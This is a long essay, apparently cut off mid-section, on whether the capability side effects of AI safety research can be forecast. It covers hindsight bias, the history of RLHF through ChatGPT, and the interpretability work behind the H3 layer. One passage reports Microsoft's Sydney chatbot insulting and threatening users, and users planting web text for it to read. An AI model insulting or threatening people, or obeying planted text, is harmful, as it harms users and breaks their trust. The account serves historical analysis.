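# Predicting the capability side effects of AI safety research before publication

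## What counts as a capability side effect, and how a forecast of one can be checked

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Some of it also makes those systems better at tasks in general, and people with no interest in safety can use that improvement. This gain is a capability side effect, or capability externality. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Researchers worked on it to improve safety, and OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT.

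A safety team might develop a training method that makes a language model assert fewer falsehoods. Before publishing it, the team has to guess what other people will do with it. Perhaps nobody outside the field will read the paper. Or an engineer may ignore the work on truthfulness and use the appendix's description of how the team cleaned its data to train bigger models more cheaply.

We can partly test whether anyone can predict the capability side effects of safety research before publication well enough for the predictions to be worth acting on, because people have made such predictions and enough time has passed to check some of them. But a prediction about "side effects" can mean several different things, and it's easy to mark one right or wrong for bad reasons.

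### What the team can measure and what it has to guess

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, define the side effect using a plot with a safety score on one axis and general capability on the other. Starting from model A, a researcher who raises only the safety score gets model B. A researcher who raises both gets model C, and the rise in capability from A to C is the externality. By general capabilities they mean abilities such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and sequential decision-making in typical environments. They don't claim that capability is bad in itself. A smarter model may avoid accidents but may also do more damage if misused, so they want researchers to report the capability gain separately instead of counting it as part of the safety gain.

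Truthfulness is one of their examples. A "more truthful" model could be one that is right more often (accuracy), one whose confidence matches how often it is right (calibration), or one that reports what it holds to be true (honesty). Accuracy is a general capability, so whether the imaginary team's work has a capability side effect depends largely on which of these it improved, and the team can find that out.

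Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring both how far a method improves the safety goal and whether it also changes a standard correlate of general capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet or reward in Atari games. Their example is anomaly detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike a model's training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve detection without much change in accuracy. Both measurements concern a method's immediate effect, which can be checked in the experiments of the paper that introduces it.

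Measuring whether a safety benchmark tracks capability works better than arguing about it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests and found the single direction along which the scores varied most. It captured about 71% of the variation, and each model's position along it became that model's capability score. They checked how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks. For MT-Bench, a conversation test used to gauge alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this measure MT-Bench looked like another capability test. Ren and colleagues also found it difficult to predict which safety benchmarks would be uncorrelated with capability.

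That last finding is discouraging, but it is narrower than the team's problem. A high correlation means that more capable models also score better on the safety test. It doesn't mean that a given method for raising the safety score will also raise capability, much less that other people will adopt the method.

Later reuse is the harder matter, because no experiment in the paper can measure it. The team's method might leave the accuracy of its own small model exactly where it was and still hand somebody an idea, a dataset or a tool that pays off three years later on a model a thousand times larger. It can go the other way too: a method produces a clear capability gain in the paper and nobody ever picks it up. A clean result on the two measurements is therefore decent evidence about the immediate effect and weak evidence about the later one. (Hendrycks and Mazeika's "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire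 for authors to append to their papers, does ask for a way in which the work could hasten general capabilities.)

### Whether, how much, and by what route

If the team writes "this will probably help capabilities", they have forecast only that an effect will occur. They could also forecast its size, such as a one-point gain on a general test or a month off the development time of the next large model. They could also forecast how it will happen, such as by companies copying the training method, reusing the data, or learning from the paper that the problem is solvable and solving it their own way.

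A forecast can be right that a side effect will occur but wrong about how. For example, a team that expects the harm to come through its code may withhold the code and publish the idea. If people wanted the idea, the team was right to expect a side effect, but its precaution didn't prevent it. The size of the effect also matters, because almost any published result helps somebody a little. If a forecaster predicts a negligible effect, one engineer finding the appendix useful doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

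Many real forecasts are too vague to check. *Expert Survey* (2025) covered research priorities for AI reliability and security, including forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow. One respondent worried that advances in dual-use capabilities (ones with both harmful and harmless uses) could offset this area's safety benefits. The worry is sensible, but it has no date, probability or threshold, and "could" is compatible with any outcome.

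### What it takes to judge a case

To judge a forecast fairly, one needs to know who made it, exactly what they predicted and when, and what happened afterwards. This includes the lag, which is the time from a result's publication to its first clear use for capabilities. One also needs a rough idea of the result's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it made compared with what others would have found or built without it.

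Forecast and outcome together give a small grid:

| | The effect arrived | The period ended without it | Not yet: the period is still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast: yes** | Hit | False alarm | Open |
| **Forecast: no, or negligible** | Miss | Correct all-clear | Open |

Cases in the "not yet" column can bias an early check of the forecasts. A case becomes a hit or a miss as soon as the effect appears, but it becomes a false alarm or an all-clear only when the forecast period ends. Anyone who checks a batch before then will find that every settled case is one where the effect occurred, so a forecaster who always predicts an effect will have a perfect record. If the forecaster named no period, the case can never become a false alarm, and a judge can only note how many years have passed without the effect.

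The grid also leaves out the counterfactual, which is often what people mean to describe when they forecast a "negligible" effect. One forecaster may mean that nobody will use the result, while another may mean that everybody will use it but would have had it from someone else within months. If a large company adopts the method, the first forecaster was wrong and the second may have been right.

### Hindsight

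All this works only if a judge who knows the outcome can still tell what was foreseeable. The results of a well-known experiment on that question are not encouraging.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, another described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two described patients in psychotherapy. Each came with four possible outcomes. A "Before" group read only the passage. Four "After" groups also read a sentence stating how the event had ended. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four endings were false. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome from the information in the passage.

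The experiment was run six times with four possible endings each, which gave 24 comparisons. In all of them, the students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more probable than the Before group did. The rise averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. Among English-speaking students, for example, the Before group gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while the group that had read of a British victory gave it 57.2%. Reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and raised them more for less probable outcomes.

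Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, Hebrew-speaking students rated this 4.28 when they were given no ending and 5.78 when they believed the British had won. A sentence in the discussion section of an old machine learning paper could likewise seem more relevant once readers know what followed.

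Fischhoff also tested whether students could set the ending aside when asked to. He asked 80 more students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, and they still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points more likely than the Before groups did. Another 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the ending had answered, and their ratings were 8.7 points higher than the Before groups'. Neither gap differed significantly from the original 10.8 points.

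People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff describes a related study in which, just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated how likely various events on the trips were. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed hadn't.

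Hindsight makes a side effect that occurred look more foreseeable than it was, so authors who didn't mention it look careless. It also affects memories of false alarms, which is easier to overlook. Someone who was quite worried about a paper that later had no noticeable effect will tend to remember being only a little worried. People therefore tend to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on the 1975 paper, describes the extreme case as a "seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

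*Hindsight Bias* (2012) reports that more than 800 scholarly papers had featured the bias by then, in domains from labor disputes to medical diagnosis. Attempts to replicate the 1975 experiment itself have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures date from 2024 and 2025, and the team behind the later one concluded that the original had low replicability. The successful study repeated the version in which people try to ignore what they know. Anyone who looks back at an old forecast faces the same task, so it would be rash to assume they are immune. However, the 10.8-point effect may not be the same for machine learning papers. If the doubling of odds did apply to them, a side effect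 that deserved a 20% chance at publication would seem afterwards to have deserved 33%.

Anyone checking a forecast should rely on predictions that were written down and dated before the outcome, and give much less weight to what people later say they expected.

### Famous cases

Even a careful judge with dated documents can go wrong by starting from a list of safety papers remembered for their side effects, because such a list tends to leave out papers that had none. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians bring forward the forces that triumphed and push the others into the background, and the same happens in the history of machine learning.

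Looking only at papers known to have had capability side effects can make forecasts seem more reliable than they are. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 safety papers go on to have a notable capability side effect, a base rate of 2%, and that forecasters warned about 100 of the papers, including 15 of those 20. Someone who reviews only the 20 cases will see that 15 were foreseen and conclude that forecasters are pretty good. But 85 of the 100 warnings were false alarms. A team deciding whether to heed a warning about its own paper needs this second count, which is much harder to carry out because nobody writes retrospectives about papers that had no such effect.

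Withholding results also distorts the record. If a team withholds a result because it fears a side effect, that effect is unlikely to appear, and no one can tell later whether the fear was justified or whether withholding the result prevented the effect.

### Who caused it

Finally, it is hard to attribute an effect to a particular paper. When a company's technical report cites a safety paper, the company's engineers may have built on it, or they may have already had the idea and cited the paper out of courtesy. A statement from the engineers that they built on the paper is somewhat better evidence, but even they usually don't know what they would have done without it.

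A missing citation doesn't show that a safety result had no effect on capabilities. In *A Mertonian Toolkit*, Muller explains what the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation", in which a field absorbs an idea so completely that people use and teach it without crediting its originator. The most influential safety results could be the hardest to trace through citations.

Much of the argument over side effects depends on what would have happened anyway, which is even harder to establish. *Project Proposal*, an online post about trading off the safety and capability impacts of research, gives what seems the best case for not worrying, which is that if you don't do the work, someone else probably will, likely within six months. The author had held back from ambitious capabilities projects and always saw someone else do them soon afterwards. But the author also suspected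 that this comfortable view might be partly due to motivated reasoning and groupthink, and knew of nobody who had examined it systematically. Even if the six-month figure is right, the counterfactual effect is six months of earlier access, which could be trivial or rather important.

Close observers can disagree about the size of a capability side effect even after the event. Christiano (2023), who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, assessed its effects in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In the discussion below the post, which took place after ChatGPT had succeeded, one participant credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Another thought that ordinary supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. They also estimated how far ChatGPT itself had brought forward the arrival of human-level AI. One said one to four weeks and the other said closer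 to eight to sixteen, a difference of between two and sixteen times.

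## Learning from human feedback: a side effect that some foresaw and others thought small

The two people who disagreed about ChatGPT were Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. RLHF is among the best-documented cases of a capability side effect, both because of their argument and because several people wrote down forecasts before ChatGPT came out. Much of the argument is about which part of the training made ChatGPT a success.

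### How the method works

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and does more of whatever earned a higher reward. Somebody has to write the rule that assigns the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It's hard to define a scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough definition may satisfy it without making a good scrambled egg.

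But most people know a good scrambled egg when they see one. The team therefore had the program learn its reward from human choices, by repeating three steps:

1. The program acts, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score clips so that its scores predict people's choices.
3. The program trains by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model.

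If the reward model gives clip A a total score of $R_A$ and clip B a total score of $R_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an option's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning.

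The comparisons have to continue throughout training because the program's behavior keeps changing. When the team collected them only at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies never ended.

The method needed little human time. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. On standard simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. The team estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so human feedback was no longer prohibitively expensive.

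Applying this to text takes one more ingredient. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model on the modified reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the model's output and $r$ is the reward model's score. The fraction compares how probable the output is under the model in training ($\pi$) and under the original model ($\rho$), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the output close to ordinary text, since the model can otherwise drift into gibberish that scores well.

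### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano thought the simplest plausible strategies for aligning AI have people judge a system's actions and then train the system on those judgments. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to considered this impractical because human judgments cost too much. He wanted to get the basic version working so that researchers could move on to its deeper problems, such as what to do when people can't tell whether an action is good.

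Language took longer than he expected. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a prototype on an older type of language model, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, but the first one came out in September 2019. He later described his timelines as about 2.5 times too optimistic.

Ziegler and colleagues built that first version using a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They collected 5,000 comparisons to teach it to continue passages in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and raters preferred the result to the untuned model's text 86% of the time. But when they trained the model to summarise articles, using 60,000 comparisons, it mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and raters did not prefer its summaries to the article's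 first three sentences.

OpenAI's alignment team then applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web pages, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. The team hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgments. It first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, involves no reinforcement learning. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring the answers.

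Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. With both models at 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. The reinforcement learning stage took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did. They added that spending on alignment was at the time more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

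The measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend could easily have missed this effect. The reinforcement learning stage made the model worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original next-word training, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on some tests. A team that checked only benchmarks like these would have reported a capability side effect of roughly zero. But customers could now get more of GPT-3's existing ability by simply asking for it. That made the model much easier to sell, though some people wouldn't call it a gain in capability.

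OpenAI trained ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, with the same methods as InstructGPT and slightly different data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue. The underlying model was from the GPT-3.5 series and finished its initial training in early 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. ChatGPT's release came almost five and a half years after the 2017 paper and a little over three years after the first version of the method for language.

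### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote that overcoming the need for a well-specified reward "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly", and they called their results a step towards practical applications. They presented this wider reach as a benefit in the same introduction that cited fears about systems whose objectives differ from ours. The announcements also covered both safety and wider uses. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described the algorithm as a step towards safe AI, while DeepMind (2017) thought such systems could scale to a variety of problems and suggested letting people give feedback in natural language.

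If these remarks count as a forecast, they got the direction right but gave no size or date. They are also the only statements discussed here that date from the method's first publication; the rest came at least three years later.

In November 2020, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, rated research areas by how much they help prevent AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction. He gave preference learning, the area that includes RLHF, one out of ten. He expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers just well enough to make products they want to use and advertisements they want to click on, which would help with "rolling out usable tech products and platforms more quickly". He thought progress in alignment generally would also speed up these rollouts, leaving society less time to negotiate treaties on AI. In 2011 he had worried that deep learning was about to take off, and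 in 2020 he had a similar feeling about preference learning and alignment, which he expected to take off in the 2020s and 2030s.

Critch's prediction has held up very well. Two years later, OpenAI used preference learning to turn a language model into a product that ordinary people wanted to use. Critch correctly predicted the direction of the effect and that it would come through usability, but he gave no probability or estimate of size, and he allowed a generous two decades. He also wrote too late to help anyone decide whether to publish the papers of 2017 and 2019, though OpenAI could have taken his view into account before publishing InstructGPT.

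In June 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that modelling user preferences can have "predictable capabilities externalities". They reasoned that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on people's preferences about tasks can amount to making it generally more intelligent. They noted that search engines, recommender systems and translation software already relied on human feedback. To avoid the side effect, they suggested that researchers model lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge. They were partly describing something that had already begun, since InstructGPT had come out three months earlier, though ChatGPT was still five months away. Their mechanism fits the InstructGPT results less well than Critch's does, because raters liked the model far more even though its scores on several standard tests fell.

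An outside reader could see the commercial interest immediately. In *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, written soon after OpenAI published the work in early 2022, Chu predicted that it would be a big deal and that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested", because the small model equalled one with about a hundred times as many parameters. Chu was right about how the industry would react but slightly overstated the result. Raters preferred the small model's answers to customers' prompts, which doesn't make the two models equal at everything.

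The evidence that anyone predicted a small effect is weaker. In early 2023 Habryka recalled that Christiano had once thought RLHF quite unlikely to matter as much as it later did for ChatGPT. As Habryka remembered it, the argument was that if the lack of RLHF were holding back commercial products, more people interested in capabilities would be working on it, and they weren't. Habryka said he might be misremembering the details. Christiano gave a different account in reply, saying he had always thought somebody would do RLHF sooner or later and his team had done it before it mattered commercially.

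Fischhoff's experiments are a good reason not to score this recollection as a miss. The same caution applies to Habryka's memory of his own forecasts. He recalled arguing for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. That argument would be a clear hit if someone found it in writing.

The efficiency argument is worth considering because any safety team could apply it to its own paper, reasoning that if the work were worth money, industry would already be doing it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply to Christiano's post, objects that markets become efficient only under heavy competition. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they felt little commercial pressure. The InstructGPT results support the objection. Nearly two years after GPT-3 came out, OpenAI's alignment team made it much more useful with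 a tiny fraction of its original training compute. An industry searching hard for improvements that took so little compute would probably have found this one sooner.

### Days, weeks or months

Christiano published his defence of RLHF research in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that capability gains from safety research are normally a small part of total progress, because there are few safety researchers and they aren't trying to speed it up. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Habryka replied that he was very confused by this, since RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

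The numbers they went on to exchange refer to several different things:

| What the estimate covers | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Brought powerful AI closer by a few days | No figure |
| Extra AI investment because of ChatGPT | Could accept $10 billion, on Habryka's broad definition | About $10 billion |
| Effect of releasing ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
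| Part of ChatGPT's impact due to RLHF | Small, since supervised training would have done nearly as well | At least half |

Christiano gave the estimate of a few days in a footnote that he added long after the original post, and he called it a wild guess. He put himself among the top 100 people accelerating AI in those years but not the top ten, and guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. The two figures are at least consistent, since 0.3% of three and a half years is about four days.

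At first, the main disagreement seemed to be over the $10 billion. Christiano found the figure totally unreasonable because many other things had also affected AI investment, such as the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions and the release of GPT-3. If each were credited with an effect that large, the total would far exceed the variation to be explained. He later noticed a flaw in this objection, which is that for independent causes, the squares of the effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

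Habryka turned out to be counting AI investment broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including what Google and Microsoft spent internally. On that definition $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he would probably agree. Another participant thought the totals were inflated, because a large technology company would have to employ about 55,000 people on AI to spend $50 billion on it in one year. The participant guessed that the major companies together would spend about $50 billion. If that's right, $10 billion would be a fifth of their spending, and much harder to attribute to one product.

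Most of the remaining gap came from how they converted money into time. Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards human-level AI than most AI spending does, so he multiplied its effect by three to five, which turns Christiano's one or two weeks into three to ten. He then added more weeks for the chance that ChatGPT had set off a serious race between Google and Microsoft, and arrived at 8 to 16. He said he was hugely uncertain about the multiplier and that an earlier version of it had been a random guess.

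To estimate the effect of RLHF itself, you have to multiply the effect of ChatGPT by the share of it that depended on RLHF. That gives at least four to eight weeks on Habryka's numbers and a small fraction of one to four weeks, perhaps only days, on Christiano's. They therefore disagree more about RLHF than about ChatGPT, and the difference depends largely on whether something else could have replaced RLHF.

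### Supervised training as a substitute

Christiano thought supervised training could have replaced RLHF, so he credited ChatGPT's success mostly to other factors. In his view, OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users and made it easy for anyone to try, and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2017 paper and InstructGPT, gave a compatible account after the launch, saying that ChatGPT was not a fundamentally more capable model and that developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year.

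Ouyang and colleagues had tested a similar question. Raters preferred the full InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a model of the same size that had only the supervised training, and 85% of the time over plain GPT-3. In the formula given earlier, these rates correspond to leads of one point and about 1.7 points. If preferences follow the formula, supervised training alone produced roughly 0.7 of the 1.7 points, or two fifths of the gain, with about a twelfth of the computing power that the reinforcement learning stage used.

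So the substitute worked, but clearly less well. A company that had never heard of RLHF would presumably have paid for many more than 13,000 demonstrations, and might have closed some of the gap. Public collections of instructions, assembled by other research groups for supervised training, were a worse substitute. Raters preferred InstructGPT 78% and 79% of the time over two GPT-3 models, each trained on one of these collections.

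Average preference may also be the wrong thing to measure. One participant in the discussion suggested that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot to the public will care a great deal about its worst answers.

In February 2023 Microsoft seemed to have run this experiment by accident. Its new Bing chatbot, internally named Sydney, produced insults and threats in some conversations. The software developer Simon Willison drew attention to a theory by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had licensed an advanced model from OpenAI, without the RLHF or user feedback behind ChatGPT, and rushed to release it before Google could respond. Branwen proposed this in a comment on the LessWrong post *bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, citing a description of Sydney's training that seemed to cover only supervised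 learning. He later edited the comment to describe his guess as confirmed.

Habryka took Sydney as strong evidence for his side, because it was built with the next best technique and he considered it economically unviable. But Sydney differed from ChatGPT in more than its training method. It searched the web, and some users deliberately planted text for it to find. Microsoft had also been in a hurry. Another participant pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, which earlier models without RLHF didn't do, and suspected that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Habryka was sceptical and offered a bet that more supervised training alone would still leave far worse failures than ChatGPT's.

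Sydney makes it harder to believe that any quick supervised substitute for RLHF would have been good enough, but it doesn't show what a careful one would have achieved. To find that out, somebody would have had to release the same model behind the same interface with and without RLHF. ChatGPT's early users couldn't separate the effects of the model, the interface and RLHF either. One had tested an earlier model's dialogue several times and found ChatGPT qualitatively better on the day it came out. Another noticed mainly that it kept track of longer conversations, which probably had nothing to do with RLHF.

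### Whether someone else would have done it

Even if RLHF was essential to ChatGPT, the 2017 team could have made little difference, because another group might have developed it soon afterwards. Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial use.

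Habryka wanted to see an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano's. The only other team he knew of was at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. He also said that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without a competitor doing the same. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which helps his case. He overlooked DeepMind, which had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But Sparrow wasn't independent either, because one of its developers, Geoffrey Irving, had started OpenAI's language-model work on RLHF.

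The technical papers are better evidence that others would have developed the idea. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was to scale it up to modern systems. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues mentioned that Böhm and colleagues had separately learned a reward for summaries from human evaluations and then applied reinforcement learning, so at least one other group was doing very similar work with language at the same time. It seems likely that someone would have built an assistant this way eventually. It is hard to say how much later, because making the idea work on a model the size of GPT-3 also meant paying 40 contractors.

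Christiano conceded that he had been wrong about when the benefits would arrive. He had wanted RLHF early so that work could start on more ambitious methods, such as debate and decomposition. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges. Decomposition splits a hard question into pieces that people can check. He had expected these methods to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but was "off by about 2 orders of magnitude".

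Curie had about 6.7 billion parameters, according to *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), so if he meant parameters, the true figure would be about 670 billion. The same paper also shows how limited such models were. When told in written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence, Curie succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the full-sized GPT-3.

This is a mistake about safety benefits, but it affects how to weigh the side effect. A team that speeds up capabilities to get a head start on harder safety problems gains much less if work on those problems can't begin for years. Christiano found this the most compelling argument against his work's impact. He could have waited for others to do RLHF and meanwhile studied approaches that worked better on small models.

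*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also argues that even a small early step has large effects later because progress compounds. A commenter answered that this is false for the exponential growth the post assumes. Suppose capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 1%. Every later milestone then arrives earlier by the same five days or so, whether the discovery comes now or in ten years.

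Another commenter replied that the claim might hold if growth is faster than exponential. In the simplest case, capability grows at a rate proportional to its own square and reaches infinity at a fixed date. A 1% gain in capability then cuts about 1% off the remaining time, which is five weeks if ten years remain but less than four days if one year remains, so early work would matter more. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about which kind of growth AI capability follows, so the size of RLHF's effect is uncertain for this reason too.

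### Preference training since ChatGPT

Preference training is still a standard part of making AI models in 2025 and 2026, but it is now one stage among several. Developers generally begin with supervised examples, as Ouyang and colleagues did, and AI systems now supply many of the judgments that once came from contractors. In mathematics and programming, much of the improvement in a model's ability comes from rewarding answers that can be checked automatically. Preferences matter most where there is no correct answer to check, such as whether a reply is helpful, how it sounds and when the model should refuse. This is fairly close to Critch's prediction that preference learning would make products people want to use.

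The direction of the side effect was therefore foreseeable. The 2017 team expected wider use, Critch had described the commercial route by 2020, and anyone who read the InstructGPT results carefully in early 2022 could see it. Its size was harder to foresee. Two well-informed people who knew the outcome, and had agreed on roughly how much money was involved, still disagreed over whether RLHF had brought human-level AI forward by days or by a month or two. A team deciding in 2017 whether to publish would have had even less information.

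## Interpretability: induction heads, superposition and the forecasts of 2023

RLHF is a training method, so a company that wanted its benefits could adopt it. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained neural network, and it mostly produces explanations, which are less obviously useful for building a better model. In December 2022, though, a group mainly at Stanford published a new design for language models and credited an interpretability paper with part of the idea. People in AI safety noticed, and during 2023 several of them wrote down how they expected interpretability to affect capabilities.

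### How an induction head works

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer's core component is attention, which scores how well the current token matches each earlier one and copies information from the best matches. Each layer contains several attention heads, which make different comparisons in parallel.

In March 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of B. Take these six tokens:

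*Ada Lovelace wrote notes . Ada*

If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later ends with "Ada", "Lovelace" is a sensible guess for the next token, even if the model never saw the name in training. The model needs two attention heads in different layers to make this guess. The first labels each token with the token before it, so "Lovelace" is labelled "came after Ada". The second compares the final "Ada" with these labels, finds the match on "Lovelace", and copies "Lovelace" as the prediction. Without the labels, the final "Ada" would match the first "Ada", and the model would copy the wrong word.

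Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for most of a transformer's in-context learning, its ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If they were right, any rival to the transformer would need some way of doing what induction heads do, and a designer could easily test for it.

### Designing a layer to pass the test

People wanted a rival because attention gets expensive on long texts. A text of $N$ tokens needs about $N^2/2$ comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a memory of fixed size and updating it at each token:

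$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the current token in numerical form, $x_i$ is the memory after reading it and $y_i$ is the output. $A$, $B$ and $C$ are learned in training and then stay fixed. Substituting the first equation into itself gives

$$y_i = CB\,u_i + CAB\,u_{i-1} + CA^2B\,u_{i-2} + \dots$$

so the weight on an earlier token depends only on how far back it is. That makes the layer cheap. A sum with one fixed weight per distance is a convolution, and the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, computes it for all positions in about $N \log N$ steps. If a text grows from 1,024 tokens to 65,536, then $N^2$ grows 4,096-fold and $N \log N$ only about 102-fold. Unfortunately it also makes the layer bad at finding a token by what it is.

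Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, measured how bad. They trained two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a special marker appears in a string of tokens and again at the end, and the model has to produce whatever followed it the first time. Associative recall is similar but has several keys, each with its own value. After

*a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a*

the correct answer is 2. Attention scored 100% on both tasks. Two existing kinds of state space layer scored 35.6% and 6.8% on the first, where guessing scores 5%, and 86% and 78% on the second, where guessing scores 25%.

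Fu and colleagues concluded that these layers couldn't reliably remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens across the text. They built a new layer, H3, to do both:

$$\text{output} = Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three transformations of the input, as in attention, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. $\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}$ is a state space layer whose memory holds the last few tokens, and $\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}$ is a state space layer that can hold a value for the rest of the text.

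Suppose one part of the layer handles the key *a*. When the model reads the 2, the shift layer outputs a signal because the previous token was *a*, and multiplying $V$ by that signal passes the 2 to the diagonal layer. When the model reads the 4, the previous token was *c*, so the signal is zero and nothing is passed on. The diagonal layer then outputs 2 at every later position, but multiplying by $Q$ blocks this output unless the current token is *a*, so the 2 comes out at the final *a*. The shift layer replaces the first attention head, which labels each token with its predecessor.

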